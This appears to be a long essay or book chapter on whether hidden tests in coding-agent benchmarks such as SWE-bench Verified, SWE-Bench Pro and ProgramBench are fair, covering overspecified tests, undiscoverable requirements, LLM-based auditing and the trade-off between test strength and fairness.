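`test_word_splitter` checks how the code was written. Suppose the reference solution is `slugify_words`, with the splitting moved into a helper function called `_words`. By convention, the underscore marks a function as private, so other code shouldn't rely on it. `slugify_pattern` is also correct but has no `_words` function to import, so it fails the test.

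Programmers had reasons to avoid such tests long before anyone used them to grade agents. Google's *Testing on the Toilet* (2015) warns that tests of internal parts need updating whenever someone reorganises the code, while tests of the public interface don't. In an ordinary project this means some extra maintenance, but in a benchmark every submission is a reorganised version of the reference solution, and nobody updates the tests to match. It also warns that tests of internal parts give false confidence, because a part can work by itself and fail when called through the public interface. `test_word_splitter` is weak in this way as well as unfair, because a submission with a correct `_words` could join the words with underscores and still pass.

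*Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes a bug in waagent, a program that manages Linux machines in Microsoft's cloud. A user reported that the help text left out one of the program's options. The function `usage()` printed that text, so the natural fix is to add the missing option to what it prints. But the contributor who fixed the bug also made `usage()` return the text as a string, and the only fail-to-pass test looks for the option in that string. An AI judge added the option to the printed text, confirmed that it appeared in the program's help, and scored zero.

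### Who counts as reasonable

A test result should show whether the agent did the task, and the agent has only the specification, the existing code and its tools to work from. If two solutions both satisfy the specification and nothing in the code favours either, a test that passes only one of them measures something else, usually whether the agent happened to make the same choice as the contributor who wrote the test. A fair test must therefore pass every correct solution.

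Nobody applies this argument completely. A version of `slugify` that took a week to return the right slug would satisfy the specification, but any test with a time limit would reject it. So people who use the argument limit it to reasonable solutions. In its *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions*, OpenAI asked developers to rate, from 0 to 3, whether "all reasonable solutions to the issue should pass the tests". A 1 meant that the tests might reject some unusual solutions, and a 2 meant that they might reject some perfectly reasonable ones. OpenAI discarded a task if any of its three annotators gave it a 2 or a 3, so one person's view of whether a solution was unusual or perfectly reasonable could decide whether the task got into SWE-bench Verified.

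This is the argument's weak premise, as the annotators' ratings show. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) reduces each rating to a yes or no on whether the tests were adequate, and all three annotators still agreed on only 981 of the 1,699 tasks. Unanimous ratings were also unreliable. Two of the researchers reviewed the 981 tasks and removed 148. They looked in particular for tests that all three annotators had approved even though the tests required an exact error message that the issue didn't contain.

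Part of the disagreement is about who the imagined developer is. OpenAI's instructions describe an experienced engineer who has the whole codebase but can't ask questions. Wang, Xu and He (2026), in *PAIChecker*, seek a more objective standard and count an issue as lacking necessary information only if a maintainer of the project asked for more. They reason that if an expert on the project couldn't work out the requirement, a language model probably couldn't either.

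This standard removes the guesswork, but a request that a maintainer can act on without asking questions may still be insufficient for an agent. A maintainer who reads a request for a clearer error message doesn't need to ask about the wording, because any clear wording will do, but an agent needs the exact wording if a hidden test accepts only one. Wang, Xu and He put such tests in a separate category and found only one case among the 500 tasks in Verified. A user of the astronomy library astropy asked for an error that says which required columns are missing, and the test requires one particular sentence.

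The other part of the disagreement is about what a developer should infer from custom and existing code. Engineers accept some requirements that nobody wrote down. ERA's *Requirement*, a glossary entry from the European Union's railway agency, uses the definition from an international management standard, under which a requirement may be "stated, generally implied or obligatory". "Generally implied" means that custom or common practice supports the requirement. Existing code can also imply a requirement. If a repository already had a function that kept the é when it made web addresses from people's names, a competent developer would follow it, and `test_accented_letter` would become fair without any change to the specification.

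Appeals to convention can go too far, though. In the SWE-bench task django-15869, the agent must deprecate the `length_is` template filter, and the test requires the exact text of the deprecation warning. Human annotators judged the test inadequate. But when *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* had two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, evaluate it, they explored the repository, found other tests that check the exact text of warnings, and concluded that the text was intended behaviour.

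The annotators seem right here. A convention settles a detail only if following it would lead a developer to the answer the test requires. A developer could learn from the other Django tests that the wording of a warning may matter, but not which words to use. If every deprecation warning in the project followed a fixed template, the developer could fill it in, and the test would be fair.

Language models don't reliably apply this idea without explicit guidance. When the same researchers asked GPT-5.6 Luna to find inadequate tests among Python tasks without such guidance, it missed nearly all of them and scored an F1 of 12.7 out of 100. (F1 combines the share of inadequate suites that the model finds with the share of its flags that are right.) With guidance drawn from earlier human ratings, such as a warning against tests that reject reasonable alternatives, its score rose to 79.4, though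 it also wrongly flagged about a fifth of the adequate suites.

### The Spec-Test Coverage Gap

In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) base a measurement on the argument about reasonable solutions. They imagine competent developers who work in the repository and have read the specification, but have seen neither the tests nor the original fix. Assuming each developer writes a correct fix, Aggarwal and Hu ask, "Would every such fix pass the evaluation tests?" The evaluation tests are the fail-to-pass tests, and the study doesn't rate regression tests.

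A fix counts if a competent developer could plausibly write it from the specification and if it works for closely related inputs as well as the reported one. Contrived fixes don't count. The answer is a score from 1 to 4, which depends on the most overspecified check in the tests. The `slugify` tests fit the scale well:

| Score | Meaning | Example for `slugify` |
|---|---|---|
| 1, directly specified | The tests check the described behaviour or its example almost word for word | "Hello World" gives "hello-world" |
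| 2, reasonably specified | The tests add only what a careful reader would infer | An empty title gives an empty slug |
| 3, mildly overspecified | The tests check visible behaviour but accept only one of several valid choices | "Café" gives "café" |
| 4, significantly overspecified | The tests check how the programmer wrote the fix | `_words` exists and returns a list |

Scores of 1 and 2 mean that every reasonable correct fix passes, while 3 and 4 mean that at least one fails. A test can therefore score 3 even if nearly all developers would make the choice it requires. This scale is stricter than OpenAI's, under which a task could stay in the benchmark if its tests covered most correct solutions.

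The scale is meant to catch tests like the one in django-16667, a task from Verified. A form field for choosing dates crashed when it received an enormous year, month or day, and the test requires the repaired code to return exactly "0-0-0". The issue doesn't mention any return value, and for other invalid dates the field already returns whatever the user submitted. A developer who copied that behaviour would fix the crash but fail the test.

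In django-13794, the template filter `add` returned an empty string when it should have joined an ordinary string to a lazy one, whose text Django works out only when needed. A developer can fix this inside the filter. But one test adds two lazy integers with a plus sign, without using the filter, and this works only if the developer has changed Django's lazy objects themselves.

Earlier audits, including OpenAI's, found such tests mainly through expert review, which is expensive. Aggarwal and Hu use two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, as judges. Each judge sees only the specification, the names of the fail-to-pass tests and the test code. For SWE-Bench Pro, the specification includes the added requirements and interface details. The judge lists everything the tests require and marks each item as specified, settled by convention or open. For each open item, it tries to describe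 a reasonable fix that would violate it. The study uses the lower of the two judges' scores and flags a task if that score is at least 3. Judging 1,343 tasks cost $94, or about seven cents each.

The judges don't see the reference solution, since it might lead them to treat one correct fix as the only one. In a trial on 138 tasks, however, showing it made no measurable difference to their accuracy. They don't see the repository either, which is a more serious limitation. Existing code can settle a detail that looks open in the issue, as with the é in people's names, so a judge that can't read the code may flag a fair test. The judge can also miss an unfair test if something in the code makes a reasonable-looking requirement impossible to meet.

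Aggarwal and Hu measured the judges' accuracy on tasks with known answers. They took 187 overspecified tasks from earlier human audits of SWE-bench and Pro, and 157 fine tasks from Verified. All three of OpenAI's annotators had approved each fine task. At least 90% of the top 30 submissions also solve each one, with patches that differ from one another, where a submission is one agent's full set of patches for the benchmark. Aggarwal and Hu refined the prompt on 40% of the tasks and tested it once on the rest, where the judges flagged 89% of the overspecified tasks and 4% of the fine ones. Claude alone did exactly as well as the pair, while GPT alone flagged 18% of the fine tasks.

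The 4% is four tasks, and the judges' flags on them are less clearly mistakes than the term "false flag" suggests. In each task, the judges found a specific choice that the tests require and the specification leaves open, such as the order of a list or the exact text of an error. Nearly every leading agent makes that choice. Under the study's own criterion this doesn't matter, because a reasonable developer could still choose differently, and Aggarwal and Hu acknowledge that agreement among agents doesn't rule out a reasonable alternative. The 4% could therefore overstate how often the judges err on clear cases. But the validation tasks were nearly all clear cases, and the study doesn't measure the judges' accuracy on borderline ones.

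Borderline tasks are common. When the two judges rated all 500 tasks in Verified, both flagged 117 (23%), neither flagged 296, and they disagreed on the other 87. Like the human annotators, two capable judges with the same instructions often disagree about what is reasonable.

Both judges flagged 258 of the 731 public tasks in Pro, or 35%. This is surprising because Pro's fuller specifications should prevent this problem. A larger share of the flagged tasks also got a 4 in Pro than in Verified. However, Aggarwal and Hu had no Pro tasks that they knew to be fine, so they couldn't measure how often the judges wrongly flag tasks there. The 35% figure therefore relies on the assumption that the judges' error rate on Verified also holds for Pro.

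The 23% for Verified is also far from the single case Wang, Xu and He found. Their category covers only exact text or values missing from the issue, while a score of 3 or 4 also covers orderings, private functions and tests of a different part of the code. Wang, Xu and He compare the issue with what the pull request did, while Aggarwal and Hu ask what else a developer could have done.

If flagged tests reject correct patches, agents should do worse on flagged tasks. The top 30 submissions to Verified solve 31% of the flagged tasks on average and 88% of the others. Part of the gap arises because flagged tasks tend to be harder. The judges flagged 13% of the tasks that OpenAI's annotators expected to take under 15 minutes and 58% of those expected to take more than an hour. But the gap remains when tasks of similar difficulty are compared. Among the quickest tasks, the submissions solve 41%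 of the flagged ones and 93% of the rest, and the gap is just as wide among the longest.

The agents pass nearly a third of the flagged tasks, so an unfair test isn't necessarily impossible to pass. They may have guessed the missing detail, inferred it from the repository or remembered it from training, but the study provides no way to tell which. Even a highly skilled agent couldn't discover some requirements, and those are a separate problem.

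### Loosening the tests

A low score on flagged tasks could still mean that the judges are good at recognising tasks that agents get wrong. Aggarwal and Hu therefore loosened the flagged tests and regraded 2,186 patches that had failed them. The patches came from the top 30 submissions and covered 108 of the 117 flagged tasks. Each had failed at least one fail-to-pass test but no regression test.

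Claude Opus 5.5 edited the tests. It saw the specification, the tests, the reference solution and the judges' explanations, but none of the agents' patches. Its instructions were to loosen only what the specification leaves open and to decline if it disagreed with the judges. Each edited suite then had to meet three conditions:

- the code without any fix still fails at least one fail-to-pass test;
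- the reference solution passes everything;
- patches that solved the task under the original tests still solve it.

Claude produced valid edits for 93 tasks and declined the other 15. Under the loosened tests, 1,331 of the 2,186 patches passed, or 61%. (Patches from the declined tasks count as failures in this figure.)

The 61% is weak evidence on its own, because loosening any test lets more patches pass. As a control, Aggarwal and Hu used the tasks that neither judge had flagged. Of these, 79 had suitable failed patches, 417 patches in total. This time they told Claude that reviewers had found the tests fine but that it had to loosen one requirement anyway. With the loosened tests, 29% of the patches passed.

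Subtracting 29 from 61 does not give the share of correct patches. Five tasks account for 96 of the 120 patches that passed in the control, and only 8% passed on the other 74 tasks. Aggarwal and Hu inspected a few patches from each of the five. In four of the tasks, those patches fixed the case in the issue but missed a related case that the deleted requirement had covered, so the original tests had correctly rejected them. Many of the control's new passes therefore seem to come from weakening sound tests, and the control mostly shows how much damage a forced edit can do.

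In another comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 got the same prompt for both groups, without the judges' explanations and with permission to decline. It declined all 79 control tasks, so none of their patches passed, while 49% of the patches on flagged tasks did. This separates the groups more cleanly, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because Claude was also one of the two judges, so in declining the control tasks it was partly repeating its own judgment.

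The main limit of loosening a test is that a patch can pass it and still be wrong in the part the test no longer checks. The three conditions don't rule this out, because they stop an edited test from accepting the unfixed code but not from accepting a wrong fix.

Some of the new passes are convincing. In django-11790, a login form had stopped setting a maximum length on its username field in the page's HTML. The original test requires the integer 255 in an internal dictionary, but many agents stored the string "255", which produces the same HTML. After Claude changed the test to check the HTML, 22 of 23 patches passed. In django-12308, the person who filed the issue proposed calling a particular method. Patches that did so failed on an input that isn't mentioned in the issue and can't be stored as JSON.

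The pylint-4661 task shows that a test can be unfair and that repairing it can make it too loose. Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, stored its data in its own folder in the user's home directory. The issue was a request to follow a standard that puts such data under `~/.local/share`. The original test requires the cache directory instead, and none of the top 30 submissions passes it. All 30 pass the loosened test, including one that uses the location named in the issue. But the loosened test accepts almost any absolute path containing "pylint", so it would also pass a patch that stored the data in `/tmp/pylint`, which nothing in the issue supports.

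If every newly passing patch on the flagged tasks were correct, each of the top 30 submissions would gain between 33 and 60 of the 500 tasks, and 28 of the 30 would change rank. Aggarwal and Hu present these gains as an upper limit on the credit that submissions lose because of the flagged tests, not as corrected scores. Calculating corrected scores would require checking the patches themselves, and they inspected only a small sample.

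## Undiscoverable requirements: tasks that skill cannot solve

None of the top 30 submissions solved pylint-4661 under its original test, because the issue pointed to one directory and the test required another. A more skilled agent would probably have failed too. An agent can learn what a task requires only from the specification, the repository and its documentation, common programming conventions, and sometimes a program it may run or a person it may ask. A tested requirement is discoverable if a competent agent could work it out from these sources with reasonable effort, and otherwise undiscoverable.

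Suppose the hidden tests for `slugify` include this one:

```python
def test_missing_title():
    assert slugify(None) == "untitled"
```

In Python, `None` stands for a missing value, and the specification doesn't cover missing titles. A programmer might return an empty slug, return "none" or raise an error, and nothing the agent is given suggests "untitled". Five versions of the task could differ only in what the hidden tests require for `None`: "untitled", "none", "no-title", an empty slug or an error. The agent would get the same material each time, and any function it submitted would pass at most one version. However well it programs, its average success rate across the five can't exceed 20%.

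The same reasoning can be used to check a real requirement. A requirement is discoverable if changing it in the hidden tests and the reference solution would also mean changing something the agent can consult. Changing "untitled" to "no-title" would require no such change, so "untitled" is undiscoverable. But if a test required "a_b" instead of "a-b" for the title "A -- B!", the specification would have to change too, because it asks for hyphens. That makes "a-b" discoverable.

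Many undiscoverable requirements come from overspecified tests, but an agent can discover what some overspecified tests require. For example, when the specification leaves a choice open, the agent may be able to settle it by running a program available to it.

### What the agent can consult

A requirement can be discoverable in one setting but not in another. Wu's *Hard Benchmarks Should Not Become Coding Tricks* describes a task about simulating photosynthesis in a leaf. The grader compared answers with one particular model, which the task description didn't name. Plant scientists can defend several other choices of constants and equations, but some of these failed badly.

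Wu didn't want to supply the constants, because that would have turned a scientific task into routine coding. Instead, the task description named the family of models and left out the equations and constants, which the agent could look up online. Without internet access, an agent might have no way to find the constants, even if it knew the model family.

An agent could discover nearly any requirement if someone answered its questions. OpenAI points out that people wrote issues and pull requests to collaborate with each other, often through long exchanges between contributors and maintainers. An agent working from a copy of the issue usually can't ask about missing titles the way a contributor could.

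The repository's code often clarifies what an issue leaves vague. In its SWE-Bench Pro audit, OpenAI gave its investigating agents the repository and let them run the tests so they could tell whether a requirement was truly underspecified or could be worked out from nearby code. The judges in the Spec-Test Coverage Gap study couldn't read the repository, so the requirements they flagged may still be discoverable.

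Convention is the hardest source to define precisely. Yao and colleagues observe that task authors routinely leave out what they expect any reader to infer. This does no harm if author and reader share a background, but an author can easily wrongly assume that they do.

### Hard, ambiguous and contradictory tasks

Wu calls a task hard if a correct expert has to work to pass it, and valid if a correct expert who reasons correctly can pass it. A good benchmark task is both. The score doesn't reveal which failures come from hard tasks and which from invalid ones, because the log records a failed test either way. Four possible tests for `slugify` show the differences:

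| Kind of requirement | Hidden test | What the agent can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Discoverable but easy to miss | "!!!" gives an empty slug | The answer, by applying the rule carefully |
| Ambiguous | "Café" gives "café" | That there are two readings, but not which one the test accepts |
| Unstated | `None` gives "untitled" | Nothing about the answer |
| Contradictory | "Hello World" gives "hello_world" | The wrong answer |

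The "!!!" test is the only fair one and the only one where more care helps. The ambiguous requirement becomes undiscoverable if its test accepts only one reading, though an agent has a decent chance of guessing that reading.

Specifications written for other purposes have the same problem. *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (2026) studies the documents that define how devices exchange messages. Besides contradictions and words with several meanings, it identifies a third problem, where the format allows a message but the text doesn't determine what the receiver should do with it. This gap can exist even when every sentence in the document is correct, because the format allows an enormous number of messages and the prose covers only some. The specification for `slugify` has the same gap, since it discusses only titles, but Python lets a caller pass `None`, a number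 or a list.

### A function name nobody mentioned

Pylint includes pyreverse, a program that draws diagrams of the classes in Python code. In the SWE-bench Verified task pylint-4551, a user asked pyreverse to read type hints, which are annotations that declare, for instance, that an argument is a string. The user gave a short example and the line that the diagram should contain. The developer who added this feature wrote a function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import it:

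```python
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

The issue doesn't mention `get_annotation`, a function that the test file imports. A solution can read type hints correctly without a function of that name, and OpenAI found that many valid solutions fail with an import error. The error occurs as Python loads the test file, before any test runs, so the solution gets no credit even for tests it would pass.

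The agent would have received the same issue and repository if the developer had called the function `read_type_hint`. OpenAI acknowledges that some models may guess the actual name, but that has little to do with drawing diagrams. SWE-bench's filters were meant to remove tasks with this kind of error, and OpenAI's annotators later screened the tasks for Verified, but pylint-4551 passed both checks.

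### Three issues tested, one described

SymPy's function `nthroot_mod` solves xⁿ = a mod p. It looks for numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. According to the issue in sympy-18199, the function misses the root x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. For example, `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)` should find 0, because 0⁵ and 17 × 17 both leave a remainder of 0 when divided by 17.

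The agent is told about only one issue with the function, but the original pull request resolved three. It also made the function work for composite moduli, meaning values of p that aren't prime. The hidden tests cover all three issues. OpenAI reports that models often fixed the described issue correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

A strong model could probably write code for composite moduli if asked. It could also add this code unasked and pass, but good engineers don't usually add features nobody requested. An agent with access to SymPy's issue tracker could find the other two reports, but it might well find the finished fix there too.

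The tests for pylint-4551 require a particular implementation, while those for sympy-18199 check legitimate behaviour that the description leaves out. OpenAI first called the second kind of test "wide", then in July 2026 renamed the category "underspecified prompts", which puts the fault in the description. Benchmark makers could repair sympy-18199 by adding the two missing issues to the description or by deleting their tests.

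### One space or two

The third case is from SWE-Bench Pro. The agent must convert entries in a table of contents to Markdown, a simple text format. The prompt specifies the spacing character by character and gives examples, but the hidden tests require something else. With ␣ marking the spaces that matter:

```text
Prompt:        "␣| Chapter 1 | 1"      "**␣| Chapter 1 | 1"
Hidden tests:  "␣␣| Chapter 1 | 1"     "**␣␣| Chapter 1 | 1"
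```

OpenAI notes that an agent that copies the examples exactly fails. An agent that carelessly typed two spaces would pass. This is worse than requiring an unstated name like `get_annotation`, which skill doesn't help an agent guess, because here careful reading leads the agent to the wrong answer.

Pro's makers wrote longer specifications to make the tasks clearer. Detailed specifications leave less to guess, but each added detail can conflict with the tests, so someone has to check it against them.

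### How often names go unstated

Ding searched systematically for such requirements. He calls each one a "specification-oracle gap", where the oracle is the tests. He mainly studied *SWE-Milestone* (2026), a benchmark of 98 tasks, called milestones, from seven open-source projects in five programming languages. The milestones are much bigger than SWE-bench tasks, changing 27 files on average, and many of them build on earlier ones.

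Ding wrote a program that lists the names, file paths and literal values each scored test depends on, and classifies each one. On held-out examples, 89.2% of the program's flags were right, and it found 92.9% of the real cases. In 25 of the 98 milestones, at least one test depends on a name or path that the specification doesn't state and an agent couldn't infer.

Across 35 published runs, build units (roughly, groups of code that compile together) with such a dependency failed 80.6% of the time, compared with 48.4% for similar units without one. This comparison can't prove that the hidden names caused the difference, since the affected units might be harder in other ways. Ding tested the effect more directly by withholding one hidden name from the reference solution and trying to compile the unit's tests. The tests failed to compile in 126 of 128 cases, which shows that one missing name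 can make an otherwise working solution fail every test in its unit.

Agents still passed affected units in about a fifth of runs, so they sometimes guessed the required names or recalled them from memory. Ding found that the gaps favour agents that reproduce the original project's names and shift scores within individual projects, but that the overall ranking of agents holds up when the affected tests are removed.

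Ding then examined four other benchmarks, and the results seemed to depend on how the specifications were produced. A third or more of the tasks had a gap when the specifications were release notes or summaries by a language model. Almost no tasks had one when the benchmark's makers had screened them or written them to fit the tests. This makes sense for release notes, which are meant for a program's users, who don't need to know what its internal functions are called.

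An auditor can also be too quick to blame the specification. *FeatureArc* (2026) tests agents on features that develop over several stages, each with its own specification. Agents failed the new tests in 1,304 stages. In 236 of these, the tests didn't compile, usually because of something the agent had done, such as leaving out a name that the tests use. But the agents could have found about three quarters of the missing names by reading the specifications, since 44.1% were in the current stage's and 30.5% were in an earlier stage's.

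When a name really is missing, benchmark makers can supply it, but this may give away part of the solution. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) proposes hints that cover only the names through which the tests and the new code interact. Each hint gives the name and its interface without explaining what it does or how to implement it. For pylint-4551, a hint could require a function `get_annotation` in the module `pylint.pyreverse.utils` and list its arguments. Even this gives a little away, since it suggests that a separate function should read the annotations.

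### Finding requirements by experiment

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) makes discovering the requirements part of the task. The agent gets a compiled program, which it can run but not read, and the program's user documentation. It must write a program that behaves the same way, in any language and without internet access. The 200 tasks range from small command-line tools to the PHP interpreter and FFmpeg, which processes audio and video. Hidden tests, a median of 770 per task, run the agent's program and compare its printed output, exit codes and files with the original's.

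These tests can't depend on a name like `get_annotation`, because they check only the program's behaviour, not its internal code. The design also does well on the check from the start of this section, because anyone who changed a tested behaviour would have to change the program, and the agent could observe the difference by running the right command. Yang and colleagues conclude that the tasks are solvable by construction.

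An agent can discover a program's behavior by running it only if it thinks of the right command. Suppose the task is to reproduce an existing program that turns titles into slugs, and the program has two undocumented quirks. It cuts slugs off after 50 characters, and it turns the title "xyzzy" into "magic". A careful tester will find the limit by trying long inputs. A single command reveals the other quirk, but a tester would find that command only by luck, because there are almost 12 million five-letter titles in lower case alone.

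Yang and colleagues describe behaviour as "borderline impossible to discover" if neither the documentation, the help text nor ordinary exploration would reveal it, and they worry that tests for it would reward random probing. Their method of writing tests increases this risk. The agent that wrote the tests could read the source code, and it kept adding tests for lines that no test had run. It could therefore see a special case like "xyzzy" and write a test for it, while the agent under evaluation can find it only by chance.

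They reply that obscure behaviour makes a task difficult but not infeasible, and that thorough exploration is part of what they want to measure. An agent can discover the 50-character limit this way, but no amount of systematic exploration leads to "xyzzy".

Yang and colleagues reviewed all 200 tasks and found no test that used an option or subcommand missing from the documentation. They seem to have missed at least one exception, since the tests for seqtk, a tool for processing DNA sequences, use two subcommands that the supplied documentation leaves out. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, a later set of 50 similar tasks, adds checks for this sort of unfairness. Even when every option is documented, a test may depend on a rare combination of them. Twenty on/off options combine in 2²⁰ ways, or about a million.

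An agent can also see a program's output by probing without learning how to reproduce it. When a program does a long calculation with decimal numbers, the last digits of the result can depend on the order of operations. The agent can see those digits for the inputs it tries, but its own program may round differently on the hidden inputs. Yang and colleagues identified five programs where this could happen, including a simulator of molecules, and found no tests that checked such digits. They decided against a general rule excluding such behaviour, because the eighth decimal place may be vital in some programs, such as one that calculates a satellite's path, even if it is irrelevant in others.

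They did make sure that agents could experiment. They supplied the images, audio and unusual file types that the tests use, and left out programs that need the internet, such as a chess client that connects to an online server.

### What a score of zero means

None of the nine models in the original experiments solved a single ProgramBench task completely. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks. These results don't show that the tasks are unfair, because a long task with all-or-nothing grading can easily produce zeros even when every test is fair. If an agent had a 99% chance of getting each of 770 independent behaviours right, it would pass all 770 tests only about 0.04% of the time. At 99.9% per behaviour, it would succeed 46% of the time. Real behaviours aren't independent, so these figures are only illustrative.

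Some agents also barely explored. GPT-5.4 ran a median of 17 commands per task, far too few to learn how a large program behaves. The four models that Yang and colleagues analysed in detail spent 23% to 34% of their actions on the original program. The study has no human results for comparison.

*ChiProgramBench* (2026) offers some evidence that missing information isn't always the main obstacle. Its agents rebuild digital circuits by sending signals to the pins and watching what comes out, and in one setting they also get guidance about the circuit's function. Over 648 trials, the average score was 28.3% without the guidance and 31.8% with it. Agents with the guidance still had to experiment, since the hidden tests compare outputs at every clock cycle, but they failed most of the tests despite knowing more about the circuit.

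A successful attempt at a task is better evidence that the task is fair than any argument about what agents could observe. *MirrorCode*, which Epoch AI developed with METR, also asks agents to rebuild whole programs and grades them partly on hidden tests. According to Yang and colleagues, its makers vetted an early set of four programs by hand and kept ones that a human engineer could rebuild under similar constraints. The benchmark now has 25 programs.

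Gotree is a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251, a job that Epoch AI estimates would take an engineer without AI between 2 and 17 weeks. The best AI versions pass 2,000 of the 2,001 tests and fail one unusual case in a rarely used command for editing dates. Nearly everything the tests require is therefore discoverable, unless the model remembered gotree's public source code. Epoch AI can't rule that out, though models also rebuilt several programs for which its checks found no sign of memorisation. It's impossible to tell from the score whether the remaining failure reflects an obscure requirement or an ordinary mistake.

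### Showing that an unsolved task is fair

For a task that no agent has solved, benchmark makers need other evidence that it can be solved. A reference solution that passes the tests isn't enough, because the same developer often wrote both. For example, the reference solution for pylint-4551 passes because it contains `get_annotation`.

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, describe a more thorough procedure. Their benchmark, BOBA-Bench, consists of 4,404 different requests from the histories of 140 Python projects, arranged in chains of 20 that build on one another. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the specifications from the developers' tests. Its instructions were to name everything the tests import and to describe the required behaviour, but not how to implement it. The checks were as follows:

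1. The developers' own code had to pass the hidden tests.
2. Claude Opus 4.8 attempted each candidate request eight times without seeing the tests. GPT-5.6 Sol then made eight attempts at those that Opus never solved.
3. Where both models failed every time, two models looked for behaviour that the tests demand and the specification omits. If they found none, the request counted as "hard but fair".
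4. Three models from different companies compared every specification with its hidden tests. They could read the existing code but not the developers' solution, and they had to give evidence for anything they thought was missing. A specification passed only if all three accepted the same wording.

The two models solved 78% of the requests that ended up in the benchmark. Neither model solved another 20% in any of the 16 attempts, and the attempts at the rest were incomplete. Cuadron and Gupta treated these failures as a reason to investigate, not as proof of a fault.

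In the first round of review, all three models accepted 74.6% of the specifications. GPT-5.6 judged 21.5% insufficient, about twice as many as either other model, so requiring unanimity effectively gave the strictest reviewer a veto. Models rewrote the disputed specifications, which then went through fresh reviews, and Cuadron and Gupta discarded 62 that remained in dispute. In the final benchmark, 575 specifications are both "hard but fair" and unanimously accepted.

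The main limitation is that the author and the reviewers had seen the hidden tests. A reviewer who knows that a test requires "untitled" may think a vague phrase about missing titles is clear enough, even though an agent couldn't tell from it what to return. Cuadron and Gupta acknowledge that the specifications and tests aren't independent. They don't yet have human judgments to compare with the models', but they have planned a review of 80 requests, including 30 that no model solved blind.

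Later results mostly support the audit. When ten agents worked through the chains, they passed the previously unsolved requests only 0.9 to 3.6 percentage points less often than the others. Most of those requests were evidently solvable. However, the reviews had led to rewrites of 22.7% of all specifications since the blind attempts, so some requests had become clearer.

The same runs also exposed requirements that all three reviewers had missed. In six projects, a model passed a hidden test when it started from the developers' code for the earlier requests, but failed the same test when it started from its own. The test depended on a detail of how the developers had implemented an earlier request, and no specification mentioned that detail. Cuadron and Gupta removed the 14 affected chains. The reviewers had read each request alongside the developers' code, which already contained the missing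 detail, but an agent building on its own code had no way to find it.

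## Whether strength and fairness conflict

Some of the evidence so far suggests that benchmark makers have to trade strength against fairness. The extra tests that Yu and colleagues generated with SWE-ABS caught many wrong patches, but the tests for about a tenth of the tasks were unfair until the team corrected them by hand. Loosening the unfair test for pylint-4661 made it too weak.

The general argument for a conflict is that making a suite stronger makes it less fair. A stronger suite checks more behaviour, so it more often tests something that the specification leaves open. If such a test accepts only one answer, it fails some correct solutions.

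Strength and fairness conflict partly by definition, because adding a test can only remove implementations from the set a suite accepts. If the suite accepts *A*, and *T* is the set of implementations that pass the new test, the enlarged suite accepts *A* ∩ *T*. Rejecting more wrong implementations makes the suite stronger, and rejecting more correct ones makes it less fair. No added test can make a suite fairer. But a test does not make the suite less fair if every implementation in *C*, the set of correct ones, passes it (*C* ⊆ *T*), and any number of such tests together still accept all of *C*.

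For `slugify`, the rule gives exactly one answer for any title made of English letters, digits, spaces and punctuation. A suite could check a million such titles without failing a correct submission, and each extra title might catch a wrong submission that the others missed.

"Café" is different because the specification leaves open whether the answer is "café" or "caf". If a test writer copies "café" from the reference solution's output, the suite becomes less fair than one that accepts either answer, and it doesn't reject any more wrong solutions.

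The stricter test will sometimes fail a submission that returns "caf" here and is also wrong about some other title. The test catches that submission by luck, but this can make the test look stronger. In an experiment from *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (Haeri and Ghelichi, 2026), a model wrote tests for a function that turns a number of seconds into text such as "1h". Given only a vague description, the model wrote tests that required "1h 0m 0s" instead. Those tests killed all 18 mutants of the function, compared with 14 for tests based on the full rules, but they also rejected the correct reference solution.

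The argument that strength and fairness conflict works better as a claim about fallible test writers. If each new test has a 2% chance, independently of the others, of enforcing a choice the task leaves open, a suite of 50 has a 64% chance of containing at least one unfair test. Under all-or-nothing grading, one unfair test is enough to fail a correct solution. How badly strength and fairness conflict in practice therefore depends on how often test writers make this mistake, which seems to depend largely on where they get their expected answers.

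### Where the expected answers come from

Yao and colleagues describe the problem with three nested sets of behaviour. The official tests check some of the behaviour the specification requires, and the reference solution has all the required behaviour plus incidental choices of its own. The nesting assumes a sound task; in pylint-4551, the tests require a function name that the specification doesn't. A test writer who uses only the specification may get an expected answer wrong with no way to notice, while one who uses only the reference may turn its incidental choices into requirements. TestJack therefore takes its tests from the specification and uses the reference only to confirm the answers.

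Haeri and Ghelichi measured how much the source matters. In their experiments, a model wrote a small Python function from a short, vague request, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a fixed number of tests for it. In some runs Sonnet also had a list of rules that the function should follow. In others it had only the request, with an instruction to cover invalid inputs and edge cases. One experiment used eight utilities from Python's standard library, and a function counted as correct if it behaved like the real one:

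| What the test writer had | Faulty functions caught | Correct functions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The request and the rules | 100% | 0% |
| The request, with an instruction to test edge cases | 83% | 68% |
| The request, with an instruction to maximise coverage | 37% | 0% |

The tests were both stronger and fairer with the rules. The two rows without the rules look like the trade-off that the conflict argument predicts, since the stronger tests are also less fair. But without the rules, Sonnet had to guess details such as how one of the utilities treats a backslash, and tests based on its wrong guesses failed correct code. The sample is small, with 15 faulty functions, 17 correct ones, and two test suites for each.

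The content of the rules mattered more than their format. Sonnet caught all 30 faulty functions from other tasks when given the rules as a list, and 27 when given them as a paragraph. It caught only 2 when it had no rules and planned its own list of behaviours to test. Rules made no real difference on HumanEval+, a set of programming problems whose descriptions already specify most details.

The size of the advantage is less certain. When Sonnet had no rules but was told to test edge cases, it caught 18 of those 30 functions in the main experiment and all 30 when Haeri and Ghelichi repeated the test through a different programming interface.

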